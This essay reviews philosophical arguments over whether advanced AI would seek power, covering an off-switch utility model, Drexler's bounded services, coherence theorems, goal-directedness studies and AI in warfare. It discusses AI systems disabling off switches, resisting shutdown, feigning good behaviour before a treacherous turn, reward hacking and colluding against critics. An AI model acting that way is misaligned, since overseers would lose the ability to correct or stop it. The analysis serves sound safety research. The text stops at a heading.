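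The argument for catastrophe also needs a claim about how far an agent will go in pursuing a useful means. Most people pursue some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone sets out to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most normal people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, not only because they would be unlikely to succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, disagree. Following Carlsmith, they find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it securely. Nobody has had that opportunity, so the human case doesn't settle much about machines.

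### Adding a second value to the off-switch example

The machine in the off-switch example valued only its task, so a gain of 0.095 was enough to make it disable the switch. Suppose it also places a value *v* on not interfering with people, where completing the task is worth 1.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.855 + *v*
- Disable it: 0.95

If *v* is above 0.095, the machine leaves the switch alone. At *v* = 0.2, leaving it alone scores 1.055 and interfering with it scores 0.95. At *v* = 0.05, the score for leaving it alone falls to 0.905, so the machine interferes. Staying in operation is equally useful for the task in both cases, so we can't tell from its usefulness which machine we have.

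Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the general version of this point. Bostrom considers what would help with a given goal, but an agent may have several goals, and survival can help with one while conflicting with another. To predict that the agent will resist shutdown, we need to know what its goals are and how it weighs them. We need to know even more if its actions are leading to an existential catastrophe, because a catastrophe would itself ruin many goals. An agent that cared about human welfare would then have a strong reason to let people switch it off. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts resistance in that case must assume either that the agent places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can often outweigh them.

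This shows that Bostrom's conclusion depends on *v*, but not that *v* will be large, since the orthogonality thesis allows a machine with any *v*, including zero. The threshold also rises with the chance of shutdown. If that chance rises from 10% to 50%, disabling the switch gains 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, and a machine with *v* = 0.2 now disables it. Operators are most likely to use the switch when they have noticed something going wrong, so a *v* that is sufficient in normal operation could be too small when shutdown is needed.

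### How misaligned the system would have to be

Carlsmith and others argue that developers will probably deploy misaligned systems and that these systems will seek power. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that misalignment can be too minor to worry about. For example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. He describes two much more serious kinds of misalignment that could support the argument.

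He calls the first "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent gives human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should. In the off-switch example, the designers might aim for *v* = 1 and get 0.05. If they got 0.5, they would still have missed their target by half, but the machine would leave the switch alone.

In "rapid swamping", the agent gives some weight to people, but it can achieve so much of something else that this weight stops mattering. If the machine with *v* = 0.2 and the original 10% chance of shutdown gets a task worth 10 to it instead of 1, disabling the switch gains it 0.95, far more than 0.2. The gain exceeds 0.2 for any task worth more than about 2.1.

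Training can produce the wrong goal in well-known ways. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and it caused deforestation when researchers moved it elsewhere.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a failure of this kind in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. It then gives every living person several kinds of tumour within weeks, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

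Thorstad replies that this would be a real danger if designers had to write a goal into the machine as a bare formula, but that language models already understand instructions much better than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the purpose was to save lives, not to cause needless harm.

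He gives a similar answer about goals that go wrong in new surroundings. A simple agent that learns to open chests with keys may end up hoarding keys, but a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why this would be a mistake. He expects such failures to become rarer and milder as systems encounter a wider range of situations, much as they do in humans. He says no known example comes close to the degree of failure the catastrophic claim requires.

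The obvious reply is that an agent can understand a value without being moved by it. A con artist may understand very well what his victims want. Bostrom's defence of orthogonality relies on this distinction, since he argues that an agent could have accurate beliefs about what is good and still not act on them.

Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is evidence about what the model understands and what it says it would do, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do. As Thorstad observes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly serve its goals by telling us, so a dangerous superintelligence would give the same answer about tumours as a safe one. But GPT-4o was very unlikely to be hiding a plan, and its answer does count against the idea that systems like it take instructions so literally that the results are disastrous.

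I think the result is that Russell's story has become less plausible as he told it, while a nearby story remains open.

In that story, the system understands that people don't want tumours and goes ahead anyway. Language models learn to understand human values by predicting text, and developers then train them to act on that understanding. This training can fail even if the model has understood the values correctly. Thorstad's paper on shutdown discusses experiments in which a few models avoided shutdown despite a plain instruction to allow it.

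Defenders also argue that small errors in values could matter a great deal once a powerful system optimises for them. In the green tea example, suppose the system considers each extra cup a billionth as good as disempowering humanity is bad. If taking control would let it make all eight billion people drink one more cup, it would consider the tea eight times as good as the disempowerment is bad. But this works only if the value of the cups adds up without limit. If the system stopped caring after a modest amount of tea, the tea would never outweigh the disempowerment, so whether the misplaced value has a limit matters more than the size of the error. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who argued in 2021 that misalignment could be catastrophic even without instrumental convergence.

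### Extreme resources compared with moderate ones

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that pursuing extreme amounts of resources would help with most goals.

His case depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but more likely than what? Suppose the comparison is with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does anything further, such as following up on his application. Doing nothing is exactly what gets Artie the job, yet it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. Other fixed baselines run into similar trouble. Sharadin's solution is always to compare two particular actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

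Pr(goal | A) > Pr(goal | B)

Under this definition, the claim that gathering extreme resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until someone names the alternative. If the alternative is gathering no resources, the claim is plausible but not frightening, because a machine will rarely face only those two options. Sharadin compares it to the claim that, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, which is true of nearly everyone and gives no reason to avoid Brett.

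If the alternative is gathering a moderate amount, the claim would be frightening, but Sharadin says it is false for a great many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with the million.

He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. The argument fails on this view too, because giving a millionaire another dollar brings the world no closer to one in which he has his gum.

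Bostrom's example of an agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps checking them partly answers the gum example. For goals that leave time for checking, extreme resources may be very slightly better than moderate ones, whereas Sharadin suggests they are exactly as good. But almost any drawback or risk in getting them would cancel the difference.

Sharadin's objection is harder to defend for open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He answers that nobody has shown that a superintelligence is likely to have such a goal. He adds that *having* extreme resources may be better for that goal even if *pursuing* them is not, because the pursuit is more difficult and can fail in more devastating ways. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

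The second of these answers is weak if the goal has no limit. Suppose a machine is certain to calculate a trillion digits with the resources it has. It could instead try to seize far more, and would then calculate a thousand trillion digits if it succeeded and none if it failed. A machine that values every digit equally should try as long as its chance of success is above 0.1%. The gum buyer is almost sure to get the gum anyway, so the attempt would make sense only if it were almost risk-free.

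Much therefore depends on how common open-ended goals will be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect them to develop because there are strong incentives to build AI that has them. That seems right for some uses, such as maximizing profit, but many of the tasks people give AI agents, such as booking a flight, have a natural end. They also point out that an agent needn't choose between pursuing its goal by the most direct means and seeking power. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too. A machine that can do many things at once could likewise do both, provided that the extra power was worth the effort of gaining it.

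### The costs of conflict

A machine that tried to take power would risk a fight with people, who could cut off its electricity, and with other AI systems, which might compete for the same resources or help people stop it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* applies ordinary price theory to the choice of whether to take that risk.

The 2025 paper concludes that a rational AI will get its resources by the cheapest means, which could include stealing them from people. But by the same reasoning, it will trade when trading is cheaper. Suppose that buying what it needs costs 10 units, while stealing costs 1 unit plus a penalty of 100 if it gets caught. Stealing is cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 9%.

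Defenders reply that costs like these fall as capability rises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that disempowering humanity would bring very large benefits and should be easy for a sufficiently superior system. Gallow is suspicious of this reply. He says a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence would face low costs is assuming something about its desires, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, we can't predict.

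He is right that a machine that minds harming people won't mind it less just because it becomes more intelligent. But a more capable machine can reduce its chance of getting caught, whatever it wants. Greater capability therefore reduces the practical obstacles to taking power but not the moral ones, and a machine with no moral objections would have less to stop it.

Greater capability reduces the practical drawbacks of seeking power only if the machine pulls ahead of everyone who might oppose it. If several systems improve together, each gets better at catching the others as well as evading them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume a system that could dominate all of humanity, and their reply is much less convincing for a system that has equals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents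 with a good chance of near-absolute power than about others.

A weaker system may do better by cooperating. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that could eventually operate away from Earth, and suggests that it might become more capable faster by cooperating with people. It could then behave well in the meantime while keeping its long-run interest in power. This is a reason to expect less conflict early on, but a system heading for what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would also behave well while it was weak.

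### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Most of these objections concern survival and resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) instead challenge the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its final goals. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take a required means to any goal it has.

In one of their examples, which a critic simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and works towards it. On the second day she stops painting, but she isn't neglecting a goal, because she no longer wants the wall to be blue. The three philosophers conclude that she was never irrational about means.

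The critic objected that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that her decision will prevent it. The three philosophers had anticipated this objection and answered that Marian can fail to paint the wall only after giving up the goal, so she never fails at anything she is trying to do. The critic replied that irrationality consists in skipping a necessary means, whether or not one later counts as having failed.

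Much of this disagreement is about what having a goal involves. Another participant in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* distinguished two kinds of agent. One judges every future moment by its present values, and so maximises

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and V₀ is what the agent values now. The other judges each moment by whatever it will value at that moment, and so maximises E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]. The first kind has a reason to protect its goals. The second would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, if it can.

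The grid system that refused an update because its expected score would fall from 99 to 90 was an agent of the first kind. The timing problem doesn't show that such an agent would accept the update. In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. It claims only that rationality about means doesn't forbid giving up a goal. Gallow, who models agents with randomly chosen desires, does find a bias towards preserving those desires.

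The participant who drew the distinction thought developers would probably build agents of the first kind, partly because humans are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be too. If the developers got such an agent's values even slightly wrong, it might conclude that taking power would serve those values better. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it relies on assumptions about how people will build AI. Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence, however alien.

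### How likely the behaviour would have to be

Thorstad thinks that the attention governments and donors now give to existential risk from AI requires "a correspondingly strong argument", and that instrumental convergence doesn't provide one. Defenders can accept much of his criticism and still be worried, because even a moderate chance of permanent disempowerment would be serious.

If Thorstad's objections persuaded someone to cut Carlsmith's 65% for the premise about harmful power-seeking to 10%, and to leave the other five premises alone, the overall probability would fall from about 5% to about 0.8%. That is a large reduction, but few people would accept a 0.8% chance of losing humanity's future if they could reasonably avoid it.

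The 10% is only an illustration, and Thorstad's papers don't provide a better number. He argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is incomplete, but he doesn't show that such behaviour is improbable. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, similarly found earlier criticisms "far from conclusive" but sufficient to call for caution about the theory's predictions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review of the evidence concluded that no one can be very confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a major existential risk or that it poses none.

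Thorstad's catastrophic claim is about "a wide range" of agents, while Carlsmith's premise is about "some" systems. If each of 100 independently built systems had a 1% chance of seeking power at humanity's expense, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many real systems are copies of a few models, so they aren't independent, and nearly all could be safe or nearly all could be dangerous. If only one of the hundred sought power, it would also have to get past the other 99.

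## The second objection: advanced AI need not be a single-minded agent

Thorstad, Gallow and Sharadin accept that an advanced AI system would have goals, but dispute what it would do to achieve them. Other critics doubt that it would be a single-minded agent.

The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the best-known version of this doubt in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that being clever is different from wanting something, and that people who expect a clever machine to seize power are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). In their view, animals evolved the urge to survive and dominate because they had to compete, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine.

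Bostrom can accept nearly all of this. He also separates intelligence from wanting, and he expects a machine to protect itself only because doing so helps it achieve a goal. In a public exchange with Stuart Russell in 2019, LeCun argued that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. By that point, he and Russell disagreed less about machine psychology than about what people will build and whether the safeguards would work.

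### Many bounded services instead of one agent

The most detailed alternative to Bostrom's picture came from Drexler, a colleague at the Oxford institute Bostrom directed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that people could get everything they want from superintelligence through a large collection of AI services, each performing a task of limited scope with limited time and resources.

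Translation is his main example. A translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text it is given. Gathering more computers for next year would not help it translate that text. Developers who train the system to be fast and inexpensive to run would also be training it not to use computation on such plans.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent system can have a small goal. Bostrom's reasons for an agent to seek survival and resources apply to goals that concern the future. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks either have natural limits or break down into tasks that do.

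The engineers in the winter blackout gave one system the job of keeping the factory supplied until spring. On Drexler's model, they could use one service to forecast the weather, another to propose tonight's switching plans and a third to search those plans for harm, and then choose a plan themselves. The second service might still propose disconnecting the hospitals, but the third would be checking for such harm, and none of the three would have a goal beyond its own task.

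Drexler argues that developers can make the services less likely to work together against the engineers by giving them different training, information and tasks, and by using several critics. A deceptive plan would then work only if every critic joined in, because any one of them could expose it.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, which in Bostrom's fast scenario means a machine rewriting itself. He points out that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a network, testing it and collecting feedback from users. Automating those tasks could speed up progress enormously without any system improving itself.

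This describes part of what has happened. OpenAI's automated research intern carries out defined tasks while people set the priorities, and a single language model handles millions of separate conversations, most of them short. But in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected broad abilities to come mainly from combining specialised parts. Companies instead sell general models that translate, write code and make plans, and run them as agents for long stretches. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later update, applies his framework to language models and still recommends understanding advanced AI through its structure, development and the services it provides.

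An agent with a limited task still has a reason to survive until the task is finished, though not afterward. If the task is a week-long software project, for example, an interruption on Tuesday could keep the agent from delivering it. How much trouble this causes depends on how long the task lasts and what the agent could do to avoid an interruption.

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it. He imagines a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Many people would like to own a system that makes them money, and making as much as possible is not a bounded task.

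Tarsney makes the commercial point more generally. He leaves open whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he expects people to choose to build agents, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Drexler gives good reason to think that great capability doesn't require an open-ended agent, but much less reason to think that companies won't build one.

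Training on long tasks adds to the pressure. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and at each step an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins it.

- An agent that never notices its mistakes finishes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its jobs.
- An agent that catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten finishes 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Training that rewards finished jobs will favour the second agent, which keeps comparing its progress with the required result and works around obstacles. This is much of what people mean by goal-directed behaviour. An operator who interrupts the job is another obstacle, unless the developers also reward the agent for stopping when told. They can do that, so resistance isn't inevitable on long tasks. Drexler also warns against assuming that a system trained with rewards will seek rewards, since the reward is only a signal that developers use to adjust it.

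### Agents with goals in plain language

Some agent designs may be much safer than others. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around language models are unexpectedly safe. In these systems, a language model reads and writes files that record the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences.

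Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are agents of this kind. Each has a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. A program adds the agent's experiences to a written memory and passes the important ones to the language model, which produces a plan for the next day. People can read the plan to find out why an inhabitant went to the café.

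The two philosophers think this helps with three familiar problems. The first is writing the right reward. Researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent flipped the red brick over instead. They could have simply asked a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one.

The second problem is that training can turn a means into an end. In a simple game, an agent learned to collect apples and shields, which protected it from monsters. It kept collecting shields even after researchers moved it to a world with no monsters. This matters for Bostrom's argument because an agent could come to value power for its own sake in the same way. A language agent keeps its goals and its plans in separate sentences, so it can drop the shields when they no longer serve a purpose. The third problem is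 that people can't easily read a neural network's reasons, but they can read a language agent's files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe from loss of control by about a factor of ten. They start from Carlsmith's original numbers, which imply roughly 10% if people develop artificial general intelligence, so the reduced figure would be around 1%.

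That reduction looks too large for the agents now in use. A sentence in a file affects an agent's behaviour only through the neural network that reads it, and developers train that network with the same methods that produced the flipped brick and the useless shields. Smallville's inhabitants ran on a ready-made language model, but developers now reward models for completing long tasks, which could give them tendencies that aren't written in any file. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini presented their argument online, a reader asked about the security of the underlying model, which had needed costly protection in an earlier, similar scheme.

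Plain-language instructions solve only part of the problem. "Keep the factory supplied through the winter" was such an instruction, and it was safe only if the system inferred what the engineers had left out and acted on it.

An agent that faithfully follows readable instructions will also follow bad ones. The philosopher Yum argued on these grounds that alignment work could make the world less safe by making AI more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shares many of these concerns, but that his and Goldstein's claim was about loss of control, not misuse.

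### Must a competent agent maximise expected utility?

Some people who worry about AI thought they could predict its behaviour without knowing what people would build. They argued that any sufficiently competent agent will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because any other agent needlessly gives up things it values. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online article on Arbital, explains this idea. The standard illustration is the money pump, and another is Omohundro's driver who circles between three cities.

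Suppose an AI purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is faster, and C to A because C is more reliable. The agent has £100 and a contract with B. A broker offers to swap contracts for £1 per swap.

- It prefers A to B, so it pays £1 to swap B for A and has £99.
- It prefers C to A, so it pays £1 to swap A for C and has £98.
- It prefers B to C, so it pays £1 to swap C for B and has £97.

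The agent is back with supplier B and has lost £3. The broker can start again.

The purchasing agent's preferences go round in a circle, which violates one of four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when its preferences meet all four:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
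- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, whatever it gets when the gamble fails.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem has nothing to do with losing money. None of the other theorems people cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. Showing this would require a convincing money pump for every condition, and Thornley thinks there is none for completeness.

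Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg, because they have no exact exchange rate between eggs and albums. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. An agent with preferential gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser.

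A trader might still try to exploit the gap. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar, and the agent may accept again, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never taking something worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone. If its strict preferences don't go in circles and it can foresee the trades, the rule protects it without making it act against a preference. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and aims to prove it false.

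Preferential gaps might be useful for safety. The machine in the off-switch example disabled the switch because it ranked a future in which it kept running above one in which it stopped. Thornley has since proposed building agents that have no preference between stopping earlier and stopping later. Such an agent would have no reason to use resources to change when it stops, though developers would have to find a way to train these preferences and keep them from changing.

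Adam Bales, whom Tarsney cites alongside Thornley, attacks the argument at three points. He finds no money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a terrible outcome, whether the chance of that outcome was one in ten or one in a trillion. The agent may be odd, but it isn't certain to lose anything it could have kept.

Bales also doubts that competent systems will remove every inconsistency. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they often vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

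| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. Companies survive such circular preferences because nobody makes the sequence of offers that would exploit them. People who cheat companies usually rely on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation, which an AI system could put to better use.

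His last objection is that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. It might value having a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, so it got exactly what it wanted even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. If we can choose the utilities freely enough, we can describe any behaviour as maximising something, so we can't use the claim to predict anything until we know what the agent values.

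These objections seem to refute the idea that competence alone turns a system into a maximiser. They weaken Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments less, since neither requires an agent that maximises utility. Bales allows that the threat of exploitation may make systems somewhat more consistent. He suggests that it may matter more how goal-directed AI systems are in a broad sense, and what goals they have.

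### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness in this broad sense comes in degrees, and researchers have begun to measure it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities when given a goal. They tested the abilities separately on small tasks, estimated how well the model could do on a larger task if it used them all, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. This comparison separates a lack of ability from a lack of persistence, which an ordinary test score mixes together. Most models fell short of the estimate, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

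*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for consistent preferences in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices came closer to fitting a single utility function. This is some evidence for the pull towards consistency that Bales allows. But a model that has to pick one of two outcomes will pick one even if it has a preferential gap, so forced choices alone can't show that its preferences are complete. Testing for completeness requires adding Thornley's extra dollar to one of the outcomes and checking whether the model then prefers it.

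A third study points the other way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same tasks many times and divided their errors into a part that recurred from run to run and a part that varied at random. An agent steadily pursuing the wrong goal should make mostly recurring errors. The random share grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting, and in several settings it was higher in larger models than in smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

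The share of errors that are random can rise even as an agent gets better at reaching its goal. If one model makes 100 errors, 50 of them random, and a better model makes 10, 8 of them random, the better model is less coherent by this measure but fails far less often. So the result is stronger evidence about what failures will look like than about how effectively future agents will pursue their goals.

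### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some critics think the argument fails on conceptual grounds. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

They argue that the premises use the word "intelligence" in two different senses. Escaping human control requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might realise that paperclips are pointless. One with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't, but it might also be too narrow to outwit humanity. If the premises use different senses, they don't jointly support the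 conclusion. The two philosophers also posted their reconstruction, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, on an online forum to find out what they had missed.

They are right that a defender must keep to one sense of "intelligence" throughout. The instrumental sense is the natural choice, and Bostrom adopts it explicitly. The defender then has to claim that instrumental intelligence is enough to take control. Carlsmith's list of relevant skills includes science, strategy and persuasion, and it isn't obvious that any of them requires a machine to doubt its own goals.

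A machine could also think about its goals without changing them if it judged every proposed change by the goals it already had, as the grid system did. Müller and Cannon's charge succeeds only if thinking well about goals brings some tendency to revise them. People often show that tendency, but we can't tell from the definition of intelligence whether a machine trained on human writing would share it.

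### Would an agent with one goal be intelligent?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks an agent obsessed with one goal would do poorly in the real world. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) traces values to the needs of living things. An organism must keep taking in food and energy or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given it many separate ways of telling good from bad, including taste, pain, fear and curiosity. Nothing adds these up into one score, and when one pushes an animal towards an extreme, others usually hold it back.

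Language models have no such needs. If a data centre loses power, the staff restore it and the model does nothing. Its goals come from users, and developers select models for being useful to people, so Heylighen sees nothing that would give a model the desire to survive or dominate.

He adds an argument about computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

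30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life offers far more possibilities than chess. No agent could examine them all, so it needs some way of ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen says this is what values are for. Language models get theirs from human writing. Asked to design a paperclip factory, a model continues with the kind of plan that people would find sensible, which doesn't involve using people as raw material.

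A machine that cared only about paperclips would lack this filter. If it set out to remove every obstacle to production, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, computer viruses and burrowing rodents. The remedies would also interfere with one another, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust.

This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything, but chess also shows its limits. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ games, because they can estimate which positions are promising. Those estimates serve only the goal of winning. An agent needs a quick sense of what is relevant, but that sense need not include human morality. And it can have a reason to disable one off switch without trying to remove every obstacle in the world.

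Heylighen also overstates how well learning from human writing prevents harmful plans. He says there is zero probability that a model would suggest human flesh as a material. Yet the chatbot that told a user it could blackmail them had also learned from human writing, which includes threats as well as condemnations of them. Learning from people makes harmful plans less likely and gives a system many values that could outweigh a gain in power, as *v* did in the off-switch example, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

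Bostrom's argument also depends little on where an AI system's goals come from. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) agrees that AI systems are artefacts whose ends people impose on them. But a system pursuing an end over a long period needs certain conditions to achieve it, such as staying in operation, whoever chose the end. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage the tendency to seek such conditions rather than eliminate it.

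Heylighen's one exception to his optimism is AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone, and they might then compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

### Capable agents in slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much that other sceptics deny. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Above all, they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has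 effects.

This affects how soon an agent could get power more than whether it would have reasons to seek it. Even when an AI agent is good enough to run a hospital's power supply, managers, engineers and regulators have to agree before it gets control, and that can take years. If most institutions move at this speed, people should see small failures of control before large ones, and have time to respond. The three researchers want governments and other institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

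Slow adoption protects people mainly from uses that somebody has to approve. An agent that already works inside a company's computer systems and finds a way to extend its access doesn't have to wait for approval. Also, while hospitals may take years to adopt AI agents, AI companies already use them for AI research.

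## The view that the people who use AI are the main danger

Armed forces are in a hurry to adopt AI agents. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new organisation that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had proposed only two months before. People who worry most about what humans will use AI for consider plans like this a greater danger than any goals an AI system might have.

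The case for this view needs fewer disputed premises than Bostrom's or Carlsmith's. It doesn't require a superintelligence or a system with reasons to survive. Armed forces already have the money, the motive and the legal authority to use force, and in the last century people acting on orders killed tens of millions of others. AI only has to make such killing cheaper or faster. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, Senator Ruben Gallego argues that replacing people with AI in the decision to kill makes killing easier, and that this makes it easier to go to war.

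### How armed forces use AI

Target-selection software combines sources such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations. It looks for patterns associated with enemy fighters or equipment and lists likely targets. Analysts check the list, and a commander decides which targets to attack. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can now do part of this work because they can sort through huge amounts of data.

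A list like this can be badly wrong even if the software is good. Suppose an area has a million adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and the software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else.

- Fighters on the list: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- Civilians on the list: 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900

More than half the people on the list are civilians, so the human check matters a great deal. Commanders may not have time for it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses AI targeting in which a strike must be authorised within seconds.

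Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. One attraction is that an autonomous drone can complete its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, but their use is not yet widespread.

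In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws, write code to exploit them and sort through stolen files. Defenders also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

Surveillance used to require many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, or about one for every 180 people in the country, and still could not listen to everyone. A language model can read every message a government collects and summarise what each person has been saying, so the number of staff no longer limits how many people a government can watch.

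### Gaza, Iran and a hacking campaign

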